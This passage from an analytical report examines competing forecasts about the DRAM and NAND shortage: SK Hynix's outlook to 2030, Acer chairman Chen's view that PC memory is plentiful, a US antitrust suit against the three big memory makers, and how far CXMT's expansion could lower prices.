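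That comparison is weak evidence that SK Hynix is deliberately restricting supply, because some of the payout comes from an investment in the Japanese memory maker Kioxia, and because construction time limits new capacity more than money does. At the end of September, SK Hynix still had 98.7 trillion won in cash after subtracting its debts.

### How a forecast of scarcity can raise prices

A supplier can benefit from a forecast of scarcity even when the forecast is honest. Buyers who believe it push prices up by ordering earlier, signing longer contracts and no longer haggling over quotes.

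Early orders have the quickest effect. Suppose an industry uses 100 units of memory a quarter and holds four weeks of stock. If all its buyers decide that ten weeks would be safer, they need about 46 more units. If they try to get them within one quarter, makers receive orders for 146 units although the industry is using no more memory than before. Prices rise, which seems to confirm the forecast. Once the buyers have their ten weeks of stock, orders go back to 100. If they later return to four weeks, orders fall to 54 for a quarter, which looks like a glut.

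Signs of this appeared early in the boom. By October 2025, SK Hynix's customers were placing advance orders even for conventional memory, according to Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Inc*.

Longer contracts affect prices more slowly. If cloud companies have reserved half of a memory maker's capacity, an unexpected order for 5% of total output takes up 10% of what is still available, so prices outside the contracts become more sensitive to small changes in demand. A laptop maker without a contract has fewer chips to choose from and may accept a price it would have refused a year earlier.

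Forecasts of scarcity have the opposite effect on other suppliers. If Samsung, Micron and the Chinese makers believe demand will outrun supply until 2030, they have a strong reason to build factories. Chey seems aware of this. He warned in July that sustained high prices would attract new competitors and retaliation by foreign governments, according to The Korea Herald's *Chey Tae-won expects memory demand to far exceed supply through 2027*. Talking up a shortage may raise SK Hynix's margins in 2027 but lower them in 2029, so the strategy is less obviously clever than Chen's remarks suggest.

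### Whether SK Hynix believes its own forecast

The strongest evidence for the forecast comes from companies that would prefer it to be wrong. SK Hynix's contract customers have put down deposits, as described above. Lenovo, which like Acer buys memory for PCs, expected high memory prices to be the "new normal" through 2030 and thought that DRAM and NAND flash prices might never return to their early-2025 levels (NewMaxx, 2026, *Lenovo Warns High Memory Prices Are The “New Normal” Through 2030*).

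Lenovo's forecast is about prices, so it could still be right if laptop makers could get all the memory they wanted at twice the old price. Lenovo also sells PCs, and a warning that memory will stay expensive prepares its customers to pay more. But it would do better in negotiations with suppliers if they thought it expected prices to fall. Micron's chief executive said in June that he could not tell when supply would catch up. Lenovo's forecast deserves more weight than his because Micron, like SK Hynix, gains from scarcity.

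Chey's comments on prices also fit poorly with Chen's theory. In July he called prices abnormal and said that memory companies should expand supply even if their margins fell, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Tae-won*. TrendForce's *SK Group Chairman Says Abnormal Memory Prices Should Fall* (2026) reported that he was worried expensive memory would raise PC and phone prices and deter buyers. In an August interview with CNBC, he said he was really sorry that prices had risen too fast.

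The apology committed SK Hynix to nothing, and its prices kept rising afterward. In the same interview, Chey compared the market to a war and predicted that 2027 would probably be the worst year for supply, which would give buyers little reason to wait. He may have been speaking mainly to governments that were becoming impatient with Korean chipmakers. But he also called the group's prices abnormal, which a chairman would not normally do if the group simply wanted customers to accept them.

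There is also reason for caution, mostly because the forecast was clearly useful to people selling and promoting SK Hynix's shares. Kwak gave the July forecast just after a share sale that raised $26.5 billion. A week after the listing, Chey said that the shares were likely to rise over the long term because of demand for memory, according to The Korea Times' *SK chief says SK hynix shares likely to trend upward* (2026). Chey had already given the 2030 date in March, so the forecast was not invented for the sale, though the company may have been preparing the sale by then.

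By 28 October SK Hynix's shares had fallen just over half from their mid-year peak, even after rising 10.9% that day. Ganglani attributes the fall to investors' fears that AI spending would slow. The company had also dropped plans to list Solidigm, its American storage business, blaming volatile markets and the slump in chip shares. So when managers repeated the forecast in October and said the shares were undervalued, they were addressing shareholders who had lost a lot of money and doubted that the boom would last.

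The fall in the shares is evidence against the forecast, but it is hard to say how strong. Share prices depend on expected profits, which could shrink if AI companies cut spending, rivals add capacity or governments intervene. Only some of these would end the shortage before 2030. The price had also risen so far by the middle of the year that it could halve without investors expecting a glut. The fall does at least show that investors were much less confident in Kwak's outlook in October than in the summer.

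In late July, Chey bought 3,620 SK Hynix shares for about 4.8 billion won ($3.35 million), his first such purchase, according to The Korea Times' *SK Group chief purchases shares of SK hynix for 1st time* (2026). The purchase is weak evidence that his optimism is sincere, because executives often buy shares to reassure others, and Chey reportedly wanted to show his commitment to responsible management.

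SK Hynix's plan for weak demand is probably more informative than its forecast. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*, report that the company plans to build the shells of new factories early, but to open their cleanrooms in stages and to install machines and increase output in line with demand. This is sensible after the losses of 2023. It also lets SK Hynix protect its margins by holding back supply, which would work better than any forecast. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, thinks that boom and bust are giving way "for now" to a business built on contracts and limited supply. The qualification seems wise while the contracts remain untested.

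### The antitrust suit

Seventeen American consumers and small businesses make a more serious accusation than Chen's. On 25 June 2026, they sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in California, alleging that the three had conspired to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM. Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case on 14 November, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026). Nobody has proved the allegations. At this stage a judge has to treat them as true and decide only whether they plausibly suggest an illegal agreement.

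Companies in a concentrated market may legally copy each other as long as they do not agree to do so. The judge therefore looked for conduct that would make little sense for a company acting alone. She did not think the move to HBM was enough, because the buyers' own complaint described HBM as more profitable when the move began. Several other allegations persuaded her:

- All three companies locked in long contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused them to major buyers of conventional DRAM.
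- Micron closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand, despite record prices.
- Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM plants.
- All three decided within the same quarter of 2025 to wind down DDR4, which was still in wide use.
- In January 2026 all three began to put nearly identical questions to customers about their orders.

The judge found the questions especially suggestive. The makers had argued that booming AI demand explained everything, but she noted that the questions began years after the boom did. The questions may have a more innocent explanation, since any maker rationing a scarce product would want to know which customers were over-ordering, but that would not explain why the wording was so similar. The companies called the suit a "repackaged version" of one the courts had already rejected, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*.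 Their formal answers are due on 7 December, and the first case management conference is set for January 2027.

Samsung and SK Hynix were among the makers that pleaded guilty to fixing DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002, according to TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026). But those two and Micron defeated a later suit filed in 2018.

The case supports Chen less than it might seem to, because he suggested that suppliers exaggerate the shortage, whereas the buyers allege that suppliers caused it. If the buyers are right, conventional DRAM really is scarce and could stay scarce for as long as the makers stick to their agreement, which would make Kwak's forecast more likely to come true, at least until a court or a new competitor intervened. The ruling also gives little support to the idea that public forecasts are part of a scheme, because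 the judge found that the companies' statements to investors did not strengthen the buyers' case.

### Acer's interest in the opposite forecast

Chen may help bring price quotes down by saying in public that memory is plentiful. Buyers who believe him postpone their orders, and sellers with too much stock get nervous. Ganglani reports that the shortage has cut into the margins of companies that make PCs, phones and game consoles, so Chen has good reason to want it to end.

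His incentive may be even stronger than Kwak's relative to profit. If a PC maker sells a laptop for $1,000 at a total cost of $970, including $200 for memory, a 10% drop in memory prices would raise its profit from $30 to $50, an increase of two-thirds. The same drop would reduce SK Hynix's profit by about 13%. The PC maker would keep the extra profit for a few months before competition forced it to pass most of the saving on to customers.

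Acer also has a smaller interest in prices staying high, because a sudden fall would leave it with a large inventory of expensive parts. It would benefit most from a slow decline that began after it had used up its stock, which is roughly what Chen predicts. That could be a coincidence, or he may have planned Acer's purchases around a forecast he sincerely believes.

### What a motive can and cannot show

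Chen and Kwak both have a financial motive for their forecasts, and their forecasts about 2030 contradict each other. A motive alone doesn't make a forecast false, because then both would be false, and the shortage would have to end before 2030 and also last beyond it.

We can learn less from a forecast when the forecaster has a motive for making it. Suppose a memory maker that expected a long shortage would announce one 90% of the time, and a maker that didn't expect one would still announce it 75% of the time because the announcement is good for business. A reader who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the maker expected a long shortage should raise that to only about 55% (90 divided by 165) after hearing the announcement. The percentages are invented, but they show why Kwak's word alone should move a reader only a little, as should Chen's word that the shortage will end.

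Lenovo's forecast and the customers' deposits are stronger evidence than Kwak's interviews because Lenovo and the customers had something to lose. Together, the evidence makes it fairly likely that SK Hynix believes its forecast, and there is little sign that it privately expects an early glut. But memory makers have often believed forecasts that turned out to be wrong. SK Hynix presumably did not expect the 2023 glut when it was planning the capacity that contributed to it.

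## Checking whether PC memory is in short supply now

Chen claimed that most DDR4 and ordinary DDR5 was available in September 2026. Evidence up to early December suggests that this was roughly true for Acer and other large PC brands. It was not true for module makers, and server DRAM remained scarce.

### What prices did in the fourth quarter

At the start of October, TrendForce forecast that fourth-quarter contract prices would rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for NAND flash. On 1 December it still expected that rise for DRAM, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). By then it had cut its NAND forecast to 8–13%, according to 권's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026).

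Conventional DRAM prices had risen faster in the third quarter, by an estimated 13–18%, Evertiq reports. But TrendForce expected the price rise for all DRAM, including HBM, to speed up from 8–13% in the third quarter to 15–20% in the fourth. HBM prices had probably lagged and were now catching up, so the slowdown affected only conventional memory.

The slower price rises don't show that supply had improved. Yicai gives two other reasons for them: price caps in long-term agreements covered nearly half of purchases, and PC and phone makers were struggling to pay more. A cap holds down the average price however scarce memory is.

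The table shows the latest price movements. The spot prices come from 권, and the November contract prices come from Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) and Eastmoney's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026).

| Kind of memory | Contract price | Spot price in late November |
|---|---|---|
| DDR4 | Record high in November, but rising more slowly | $42.71 per 8-gigabit chip, down 0.95% on the previous trading day |
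| Ordinary DDR5 | Rising, within the 10–15% forecast for conventional DRAM | $60.33 per 16-gigabit chip, down 0.71% |
| Server DRAM | Rising, with caps for many large customers | Large customers buy mostly on contract |
| HBM | Probably rising faster than conventional DRAM | Makers sell it on contract |
| NAND flash, used in SSDs | Up 8–13% over the quarter (forecast), but the type used in memory cards fell 8% in November | $13.79 per 512 gigabits, down 3.18% on the previous reading |

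Of the contract prices in the table, only the one for memory-card NAND fell. If conventional DRAM rose by 15.5% in the third quarter and 12.5% in the fourth, the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges, the increase slowed, but a buyer still paid about 30% more at the end of the year than in the middle.

Shop prices are also a poor guide to contract prices. In *RAM-Preise*, Jakobi (2026) put the cheapest 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits in Germany at about €490 in December. A kit of that size needs sixteen 16-gigabit chips, which would have cost $965 on the spot market in late November. The kits were selling for much less than that, so the module makers had probably bought the chips on contract or months earlier. A shop price reflects a mixture of old and new costs, and it doesn't show what Acer pays for its next order or how much memory it can get.

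### DDR4 and ordinary DDR5

In September Chen even called DDR4 oversupplied, according to Natsu. The spot market two months later gave that claim limited support. *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026) described sellers cutting prices to clear their stock while buyers waited for further falls, with DDR4 the weakest kind of DRAM. The daily falls were small, though. On 17 November the price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell by 0.24% and the DDR5 price was unchanged, according to Eastmoney's *机构：DDR5 16Gb (2Gx8) 4800/5600现货均价较上日持平* (2026).

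The level of the spot price is harder to reconcile with Chen's account. The contract price of the same DDR4 chip was $26 at the end of September. Even if it had risen another 15% since then, to $29.90, the late-November spot price would have been 43% higher. Few people would pay that much extra if they could order DDR4 at the contract price. The gap suggests that makers were offering contract prices only to some customers, or only in limited quantities, which would mean a shortage for everyone else.

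Spot trading is thin, so a few sellers with high asking prices may have kept the average spot price up. The gap between spot and contract prices was also narrowing in November, as spot prices fell and contract prices rose. But in a glut, sellers usually dump chips on the spot market for less than the contract price, and DDR4 spot prices were still far above contract prices.

DDR4 also cost more than DDR5 on the spot market, at about $43 per gigabyte compared with about $30. This is probably because makers have been winding down DDR4 while owners of older machines cannot switch to DDR5. Chen's description therefore seems more plausible for ordinary DDR5 than for DDR4, even though DDR4 was his main example of oversupply.

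PC makers' behaviour is consistent with there being enough DDR5 now but no certainty of enough later. Evertiq reports that in October they were still buying aggressively because they expected memory to be tight in 2027. They could do this only because memory makers were delivering, but they probably wouldn't have done it if they had expected plenty of cheap memory a few months later.

Some Chinese companies had also begun postponing purchases because DRAM cost more than twice as much as at the end of 2025, according to Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), which summarises a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Some of these companies presumably still needed the memory and would buy it if the price fell.

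Not every PC brand has had Acer's experience. In June the chairman of MSI, a Taiwanese company best known for gaming PCs, said memory makers told it only month by month how much memory it would get, according to TechNews's *微星徐祥：記憶體供貨能見度僅一個月* (2026). This made it hard for MSI to quote prices to business customers. Supply may have improved in the three months before Chen spoke, but Acer's position was probably better than average.

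### The fastest laptop memory

Chen made an exception for LPDDR5X-9600, the low-power laptop DRAM. On the same day, Taiwanese financial commentator Yeh Yu-shuo similarly thought that supplies of some DDR5 specifications were still tight but that people should not describe the whole market as short, according to 三立新聞網's *宏碁陳俊聖吐「記憶體沒很缺」！專家警告1事* (2026).

Chen may have been too quick to treat this exception as minor. Apple's MacBook Air, which sells in large numbers, also uses low-power DRAM. In August 2026 the memory shortage delayed deliveries of some versions to the end of the month or past September, according to DIGITIMES's *記憶體荒延燒MacBook Air缺貨 揭開全球PC市場困境* (2026). Apple warned in its back-to-school advertising that supply was limited, which it rarely does.

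Apple buys far more memory than Acer, but its size evidently didn't protect it completely. The delays show that a shortage of one type of memory can affect an ordinary, popular laptop, but they came before Chen's remarks and don't show that Apple was still short of memory in December.

### Server DRAM and HBM

Early in the fourth quarter, some Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for server DRAM, except for the volumes they had committed to in long-term agreements. North American cloud companies quickly took that memory instead, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*.

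Other customers were waiting to buy the chips from the cancelled orders at the going price. If supply had matched demand, the cancellations would have left makers with unsold chips and pushed prices down. The waiting customers are better evidence of a shortage than any price increase, because they show that some buyers had not been getting all they wanted.

After settling their long-term agreements, most of the same American companies ordered more RDIMMs, the memory modules used in servers. These orders were the main cause of the third quarter's rise in contract prices, Yicai reports. The companies wanted the modules partly for ordinary servers that run AI agents. Makers could not keep up because they were short of wafers, components, and packaging and testing capacity.

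TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high (4.69 / 1.04). Part of that increase comes from a shift towards HBM and other expensive products, but most of it must be higher prices for much the same amount of memory.

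Nobody, including Chen, seems to dispute that HBM is scarce. As long as other buyers are ready to take every cancelled server order, memory makers have little reason to move wafers back to PC memory.

### SSDs

Supply loosened faster for SSDs than for any kind of DRAM. In October, TrendForce expected price rises to speed up only for data-centre SSDs. It thought demand for them, measured in bits, would grow by more than 80% in 2026, and makers had already committed most of the additional supply.

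By the middle of the quarter, Chinese cloud companies were cutting their SSD orders for 2027 because they could not get enough AI processors, they had large stocks, and their AI services were taking longer than expected to make money. North American companies ordered more, as they had with server DRAM, but this time the increase was not enough to make up for the cuts.

*낸드플래시 가격 20% 내려, 내년 1분기부터 계약가격도 하락 전망* (서, 2026) reports that the spot price of NAND flash had dropped by more than 20% by 20 November and that contract prices might follow in early 2027. The contract price of the NAND used in USB drives and memory cards fell to $28.20 in November, its first fall in 23 months. Scarcity helped to cause that fall. Edaily reports that customers had switched to other kinds of NAND because this one had become so expensive and they could not get enough of it.

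Chen was therefore right about SSDs, or at least early. They had become easier to get by December, although TrendForce still expected NAND contract prices to rise over the quarter. The shortage eased partly because PC brands were fitting smaller SSDs in mainstream models to save money.

### Why module makers were short when Acer was not

The strongest case against Chen's view comes from Taiwanese module makers. C.K. Chang, the head of Apacer, warned in July that the big memory makers might supply module makers with only 30% as much in 2027 as in 2026. He said Apacer's main danger was now getting no chips, rather than paying too much for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%* (2026). In September, four days before Chen spoke, Han reported the supply notices that Team Group's general manager described, and also reported that long-term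 agreements would worsen the imbalance in 2027.

On 27 October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. The sources were probably describing the supply that makers would leave for module makers and other customers without long-term agreements. They could not plausibly have meant total output, because SK Hynix had just shipped about 10% more DRAM than in the previous quarter and TrendForce expected the industry's shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter.

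Chang's warning is also about who gets the chips. He estimated that server-related uses already took up about 60% of DRAM capacity. Suppose makers produce 100 units one year and send 60 to servers, 30 to PC and phone brands and 10 to module makers. The next year they produce 115 units and send 85 to servers, 27 to the brands and 3 to module makers. Total output has grown by 15%, but supply has fallen by 70% for module makers and 10% for the brands.

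If the brands also sell 10% fewer devices, they need 10% less memory and have no shortage. Something close to this seems to have happened to the big PC brands in 2026, when they were still getting their agreed volumes while laptop shipments were on course to fall by about a tenth. Acer could also draw on its large stock. A module maker has a weaker claim on the chips and gets what remains after the larger customers.

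This also explains why Chen could meet eager sellers during a shortage. A trader who bought DDR4 at a high price and sees spot prices slipping will offer it to Acer. Apacer would have little use for those chips if they cost more than a finished module sells for.

The module makers' warnings deserve some caution because these companies gain when customers expect scarcity. Apacer had increased its inventory by 48% in one quarter, to NT$12.4 billion ($383 million), and was arranging a loan of up to NT$4 billion, partly to buy more chips. It would lose a lot of money if prices fell suddenly. But management would have little reason to borrow for expensive chips if it didn't believe supply would stay short, so Chang's warning about 2027 was probably sincere. He raised a 70% drop only as a possibility, though, and nobody had measured one by December.

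### The dispute between Chen and Kuo Che-jung

Chen's loudest critic was Kuo Che-jung, a well-known stock analyst in Taiwan. According to 三立新聞網's *郭哲榮怒了！呼籲投資人「勿買宏碁股票」 重砲批董座陳俊聖不懂 AI* (2026), Kuo argued that the growth of AI was irreversible and bound to make memory tight, and that Chen did not understand this. Kuo compared Acer with Wistron, a Taiwanese manufacturer whose share price had risen eightfold as it moved into AI servers. He suggested Chen's remarks were sour grapes and told investors not to buy Acer's shares.

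According to 三立新聞網, Chen based his case on the growing supply of DDR4 and DDR5, some of it from China, that he could see as a buyer.

Kuo's evidence has little bearing on Chen's claim about current memory supply. Wistron's share price shows that AI servers have been a good business, which is consistent with Chen's claim, but it does not show whether a laptop maker can get ordinary DDR5. Even if Kuo is right that Acer has failed to profit from AI, that would not make Chen less reliable about the offers his purchasing staff receive.

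Kuo has the better argument about what could happen next. Strong AI demand can draw more wafers away from PCs, so a comfortable supply in September could disappear by the following summer. Chen's quotes from suppliers cannot rule that out. American cloud companies quickly took up the cancelled Chinese orders, which suggests that Kuo was right about the strength of server demand.

Chou Tai-yun, the analyst who had limited Chen's remarks to PC memory, advised investors not to sell heavily unless cloud companies' capital spending, HBM contract prices and memory companies' gross margins all weakened at the same time, according to 三立新聞網. HBM prices were probably still rising in the fourth quarter, which would mean his condition had not been met. But his test is for shareholders in memory companies, and PC memory could become plentiful well before all three measures fell.

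## Estimating how far Chinese memory makers can lower prices

Chen's forecast depends on Chinese companies adding enough memory in 2027 to push prices down. Lee reports that Chen already found Chinese supply disruptive to pricing in September 2026. The two companies that matter are CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes NAND flash. Both are growing quickly, but CXMT will probably add only about 3–5% to the world's DRAM output in 2027, and it supplies Chinese customers first. The added supply could keep prices lower than they would otherwise be, but it is unlikely to end the shortage by itself.

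### CXMT's output and plans

CXMT started in Hefei in 2016 and launched its first DDR4 chip in 2019. It now has three factories in Hefei and Beijing and makes DDR4, DDR5 and the low-power versions used in phones and thin laptops, according to Liao's *CXMT IPO*. One flagship smartphone already uses its LPDDR6, the newest low-power standard, according to China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026).

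In July 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) put CXMT's share of the world's DRAM at roughly 9%, measured in bits, and expected it to reach about 11% by 2028. CXMT's share of DRAM revenue was 10% in the second quarter and 9% in the third, compared with 5% in the third quarter a year earlier, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). The share slipped in the third quarter, even though CXMT's revenue rose 19%, because SK Hynix's DRAM revenue rose more than 40%.

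Chen expected Chinese makers to add capacity for older kinds of memory, but CXMT is shifting to newer ones. Counterpoint Research expects DDR5 and its low-power equivalent to approach 75% of CXMT's output. This helps buyers of new laptops, which use those standards, more than buyers of DDR4. CXMT also advertises low-power DRAM faster than the LPDDR5X-9600 that Acer had trouble getting, but that doesn't show that CXMT can make the part in volume or that anyone has approved it for the laptops Chen had in mind.

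*China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed forecast of CXMT's capacity. The table compares this forecast with an estimate by the bank Nomura, reported in *CXMT projected to further soar as it narrows gap with Samsung* (Liu, 2026). The third row is the first row minus the second.

| Wafers a month at year-end | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
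|---|---|---|---|---|
| All CXMT DRAM (Wang and colleagues) | 265,000 | 350,000 | 420,000 | 500,000 |
| HBM only (Wang and colleagues) | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Left for ordinary DRAM | 260,000 | 320,000 | 365,000 | 400,000 |
| All CXMT DRAM (Nomura) | 280,000 | 350,000 | no figure | 550,000 |

Much of the growth after 2026 depends on a new site in Shanghai, which should reach volume production in 2027. CXMT aims to double its capacity by 2030 and triple it by 2035, according to Counterpoint Research. It also aims for 30% of the DRAM market by 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*). That looks very ambitious, since Counterpoint Research doesn't expect CXMT to pass 20% of the world's DRAM bits until 2035.

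### Whether CXMT is close to Micron's size

In July 2026 several outlets reported that CXMT was catching up with Micron. A typical example is TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026), which draws on work by the investment research firm Citrini. The headline exaggerates CXMT's growth because it compares a monthly figure from 2020 with a quarterly one from 2025. The quarterly figure comes to 240,000 wafers a month, so output grew sixfold rather than eighteenfold.

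The main claim is still right if one counts only wafers. Citrini expected CXMT to reach 350,000 to 375,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Wang and colleagues estimate that Micron will have about 385,000.

CXMT had 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, less than half of Micron's 21%. It therefore earns roughly half as much per wafer as Micron, and lower prices probably explain only a small part of that gap. The main reasons are that CXMT uses older processes, which fit fewer bits on a wafer, and discards more faulty chips. Wang and colleagues expect it to have about 17% of the world's DRAM wafers at the end of 2027 but only 12% of the bits shipped that year. A CXMT wafer would then produce about 30% fewer bits than the world average, even though the other makers give up bits by using more of their wafers for HBM.

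### How much memory CXMT could add by the end of 2027

The table's figures for the start and end of each year average about 290,000 wafers a month for CXMT's ordinary DRAM in 2026 and 342,500 in 2027, an increase of 18%. If each wafer also yields 10% more bits in 2027, because CXMT improves its process and discards fewer chips, its output of ordinary DRAM would grow by 30%. If the world makes 100 units of DRAM in 2026 and CXMT makes 10 of them, CXMT would add three units in 2027.

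Wang and colleagues' forecast of a 12% share implies a little more. If world output grows to 125 units, in line with the 25% growth SK Hynix expects, CXMT would make 15 of them, five more than before.

Demand should grow by far more than that. Wang and colleagues expect DRAM supply to fall short by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and a low-to-mid-teens percentage in 2027. With shortfalls of 8% and 13%, demand would rise from about 109 units to about 144. CXMT's three to five extra units would cover between a twelfth and a seventh of that 35-unit increase. Even after counting the Chinese expansion, the gap in 2027 would be about 19 units. To close it alone, CXMT would have to more than triple its output in one year.

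These numbers depend heavily on AI spending. If demand grew by only half as much, to about 126 units, supply would almost match it and CXMT's extra output could create a surplus. SemiAnalysis sells its memory forecasts to investors and has predicted a severe shortage since February, so it may be slow to notice if the shortage eases.

A few extra units can still have a noticeable effect on prices, because buyers of memory don't cut back much when it gets more expensive. If they buy 1% less for every 5% rise in price, adding three to five units to a market of about 120 would make prices very roughly 12–20% lower than they would have been without CXMT's expansion. The 5-to-1 ratio is only a guess. Prices could still rise, because the estimate is relative to a hypothetical 2027 in which CXMT didn't grow.

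Chen's mechanism looks stronger for PCs alone. If PCs use 12 of the world's 100 units of memory, which is also an assumption, three more units would increase their supply by a quarter. But CXMT would have to sell all of its extra memory to PC makers, and the big three would have to keep selling them as much as before.

### Where CXMT's chips go instead

CXMT gives most of its capacity to Chinese customers such as Huawei, which leaves little for international PC brands, according to TechNode's *Sources say HP, Asus, and Acer begin adopting CXMT memory chips* (2026). Chinese customers also want memory for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* reports that servers' share of CXMT's revenue rose from 8.4% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. In China Daily's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026), the AI expert Guo Tao said AI servers were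 the main driver of CXMT's growth.

In the summer of 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, agreed to buy over $7 billion of server DRAM from CXMT over five years, and Tencent, another Chinese internet company, signed a $3 billion deal, Tom's Hardware reports. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter was $17.8 billion, so the two contracts together are worth less than two months of sales. They show which customers CXMT has been pursuing, but they commit little of its output.

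Reports differ on how far ahead other buyers have booked the rest of CXMT's output. *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory* (Lee, 2026) cites PC supply-chain sources who said in July that CXMT had orders through the end of 2027. TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus* cites Nikkei's sources, who said a month later that buyers could not book beyond the current quarter. Both could be true if CXMT makes long commitments to favoured customers and sells to everyone else one quarter at a time. In November its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, said it had signed long-term agreements with several major customers (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*).

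Some Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for server DRAM in the fourth quarter, which could help PC makers. If those cuts extend to CXMT, it will have more chips to sell to others, and American cloud companies are less likely to buy them than they were to buy Samsung's.

HBM is the other use competing for CXMT's wafers. US export controls announced in December 2024 restrict sales of advanced HBM to China, so Chinese AI companies need a domestic source. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to press CXMT to supply it. They forecast that CXMT will add capacity for 150,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 2028, and that 70,000 of those wafers will go to HBM. They also estimate that only about a quarter of CXMT's eight-layer HBM stacks work, after losses at both the chip and stacking stages.

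For now, CXMT has a good commercial reason to favor ordinary DRAM over HBM, because ordinary DRAM is more profitable for it. Its prospectus includes no dedicated HBM project. The main risk to laptop buyers is that the Chinese government may care more about AI than about CXMT's profits and push the company to make HBM instead.

Chips sold inside China can still help buyers abroad. If Xiaomi puts CXMT memory in a phone, it doesn't need to buy that memory from Samsung, which can then sell it to someone else. But Samsung would probably earn more by selling those chips to a cloud company, or by using the wafers for HBM, than by selling to Acer. Chinese supply would therefore help AI companies first while their demand stays strong.

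### Equipment limits and US blacklists

CXMT cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print very small features on chips. Wang and colleagues think its next manufacturing process can work without them, as one of Micron's processes did, but will be harder to design and run. Counterpoint Research thinks the restrictions could push CXMT to adopt new chip designs before its rivals. An early switch could matter a lot in the 2030s, but it will not add many chips to the supply in 2027.

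The limits have slowed CXMT less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues estimate that it will add capacity for 85,000 wafers a month in 2026, compared with 105,000 for the big three combined. They expect the big three to add nearly three times as much as CXMT in 2027, so even if new supply brings prices down after that, most of it may not be Chinese. The embargo could also tighten. Tom's Hardware reports that Nomura's pessimistic case, which assumes restrictions on equipment and materials, cuts CXMT's forecast profits for 2027 and 2028 by about a third.

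US law does not prevent a PC maker from buying CXMT's chips. CXMT is on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of businesses with alleged links to the Chinese military, but the listing doesn't bar Apple from buying its chips, according to *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026). The listing mostly makes a purchase politically awkward.

CXMT sued the Defense Department in August to get off the list. A Shanghai compliance lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) thought recent rulings involving other Chinese companies showed judges were willing to scrutinize the government's evidence. A win would make American brands more comfortable buying from CXMT, but it would not increase the number of wafers the company can produce.

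Lee's supply-chain sources also said the US had planned to put CXMT on its entity list, which restricts what American companies can export to the businesses on it, but had not announced this. Such a listing would hurt CXMT's expansion more than the Pentagon's list does, because CXMT needs foreign equipment.

Section 5949 of the US defence authorization act for 2023, as passed, bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain CXMT or YMTC chips. A PC maker that sells the same laptop to agencies and shops would have to keep those chips out of it or build two versions. The ban takes effect in December 2027, when Chen expects PC prices to be falling.

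PC makers are also afraid of offending their existing suppliers. "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment," an executive at one PC maker told Nikkei, according to TechRadar. The fear makes sense during a shortage, when Samsung may sell fewer chips to a PC maker that offends it and CXMT cannot make up the difference. It should fade once memory is plentiful, but PC makers would then have less need for CXMT.

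### Which companies buy Chinese memory

A computer maker has to test a new supplier's memory for months before using it, checking signals, heat and compatibility with each model. Nikkei's sources said HP, Asus and Acer finished this testing around the middle of 2026. According to *HP, Asus and Acer reportedly turn to CXMT for laptop memory* (Wang, 2026), they have since used small quantities of CXMT's chips in a few budget laptops sold outside the United States. This is the best evidence of purchases by international PC brands, but it comes from unnamed people in the supply chain.

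Acer has come fairly close to confirming it. Manuel Linning, one of its marketing directors, said the company was looking at smaller and new memory vendors but didn't name any, according to Tom's Guide's *RAM prices keep rising in 2026*.

The evidence on Dell is mixed. Tom's Guide reported that Dell was testing CXMT's memory. By June, *Chinese memory brands ditch Samsung and Micron* (Liu, 2026) listed Dell among the companies already adopting Chinese DDR5, but the August reports based on Nikkei don't name Dell.

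Apple was negotiating with both CXMT and YMTC in the summer of 2026 for chips to use in devices sold in China, according to *Apple seeks to buy Chinese-made memory chips with lobbying push* (2026). Tim Cook, its chief executive at the time, appealed to US officials to soften the political reaction, but some of them objected. Apple was also testing devices with CXMT's DRAM, according to Moon (2026) in *Apple reportedly testing RAM chips from US-blocked Chinese company*. These reports don't show that Apple bought chips from either company.

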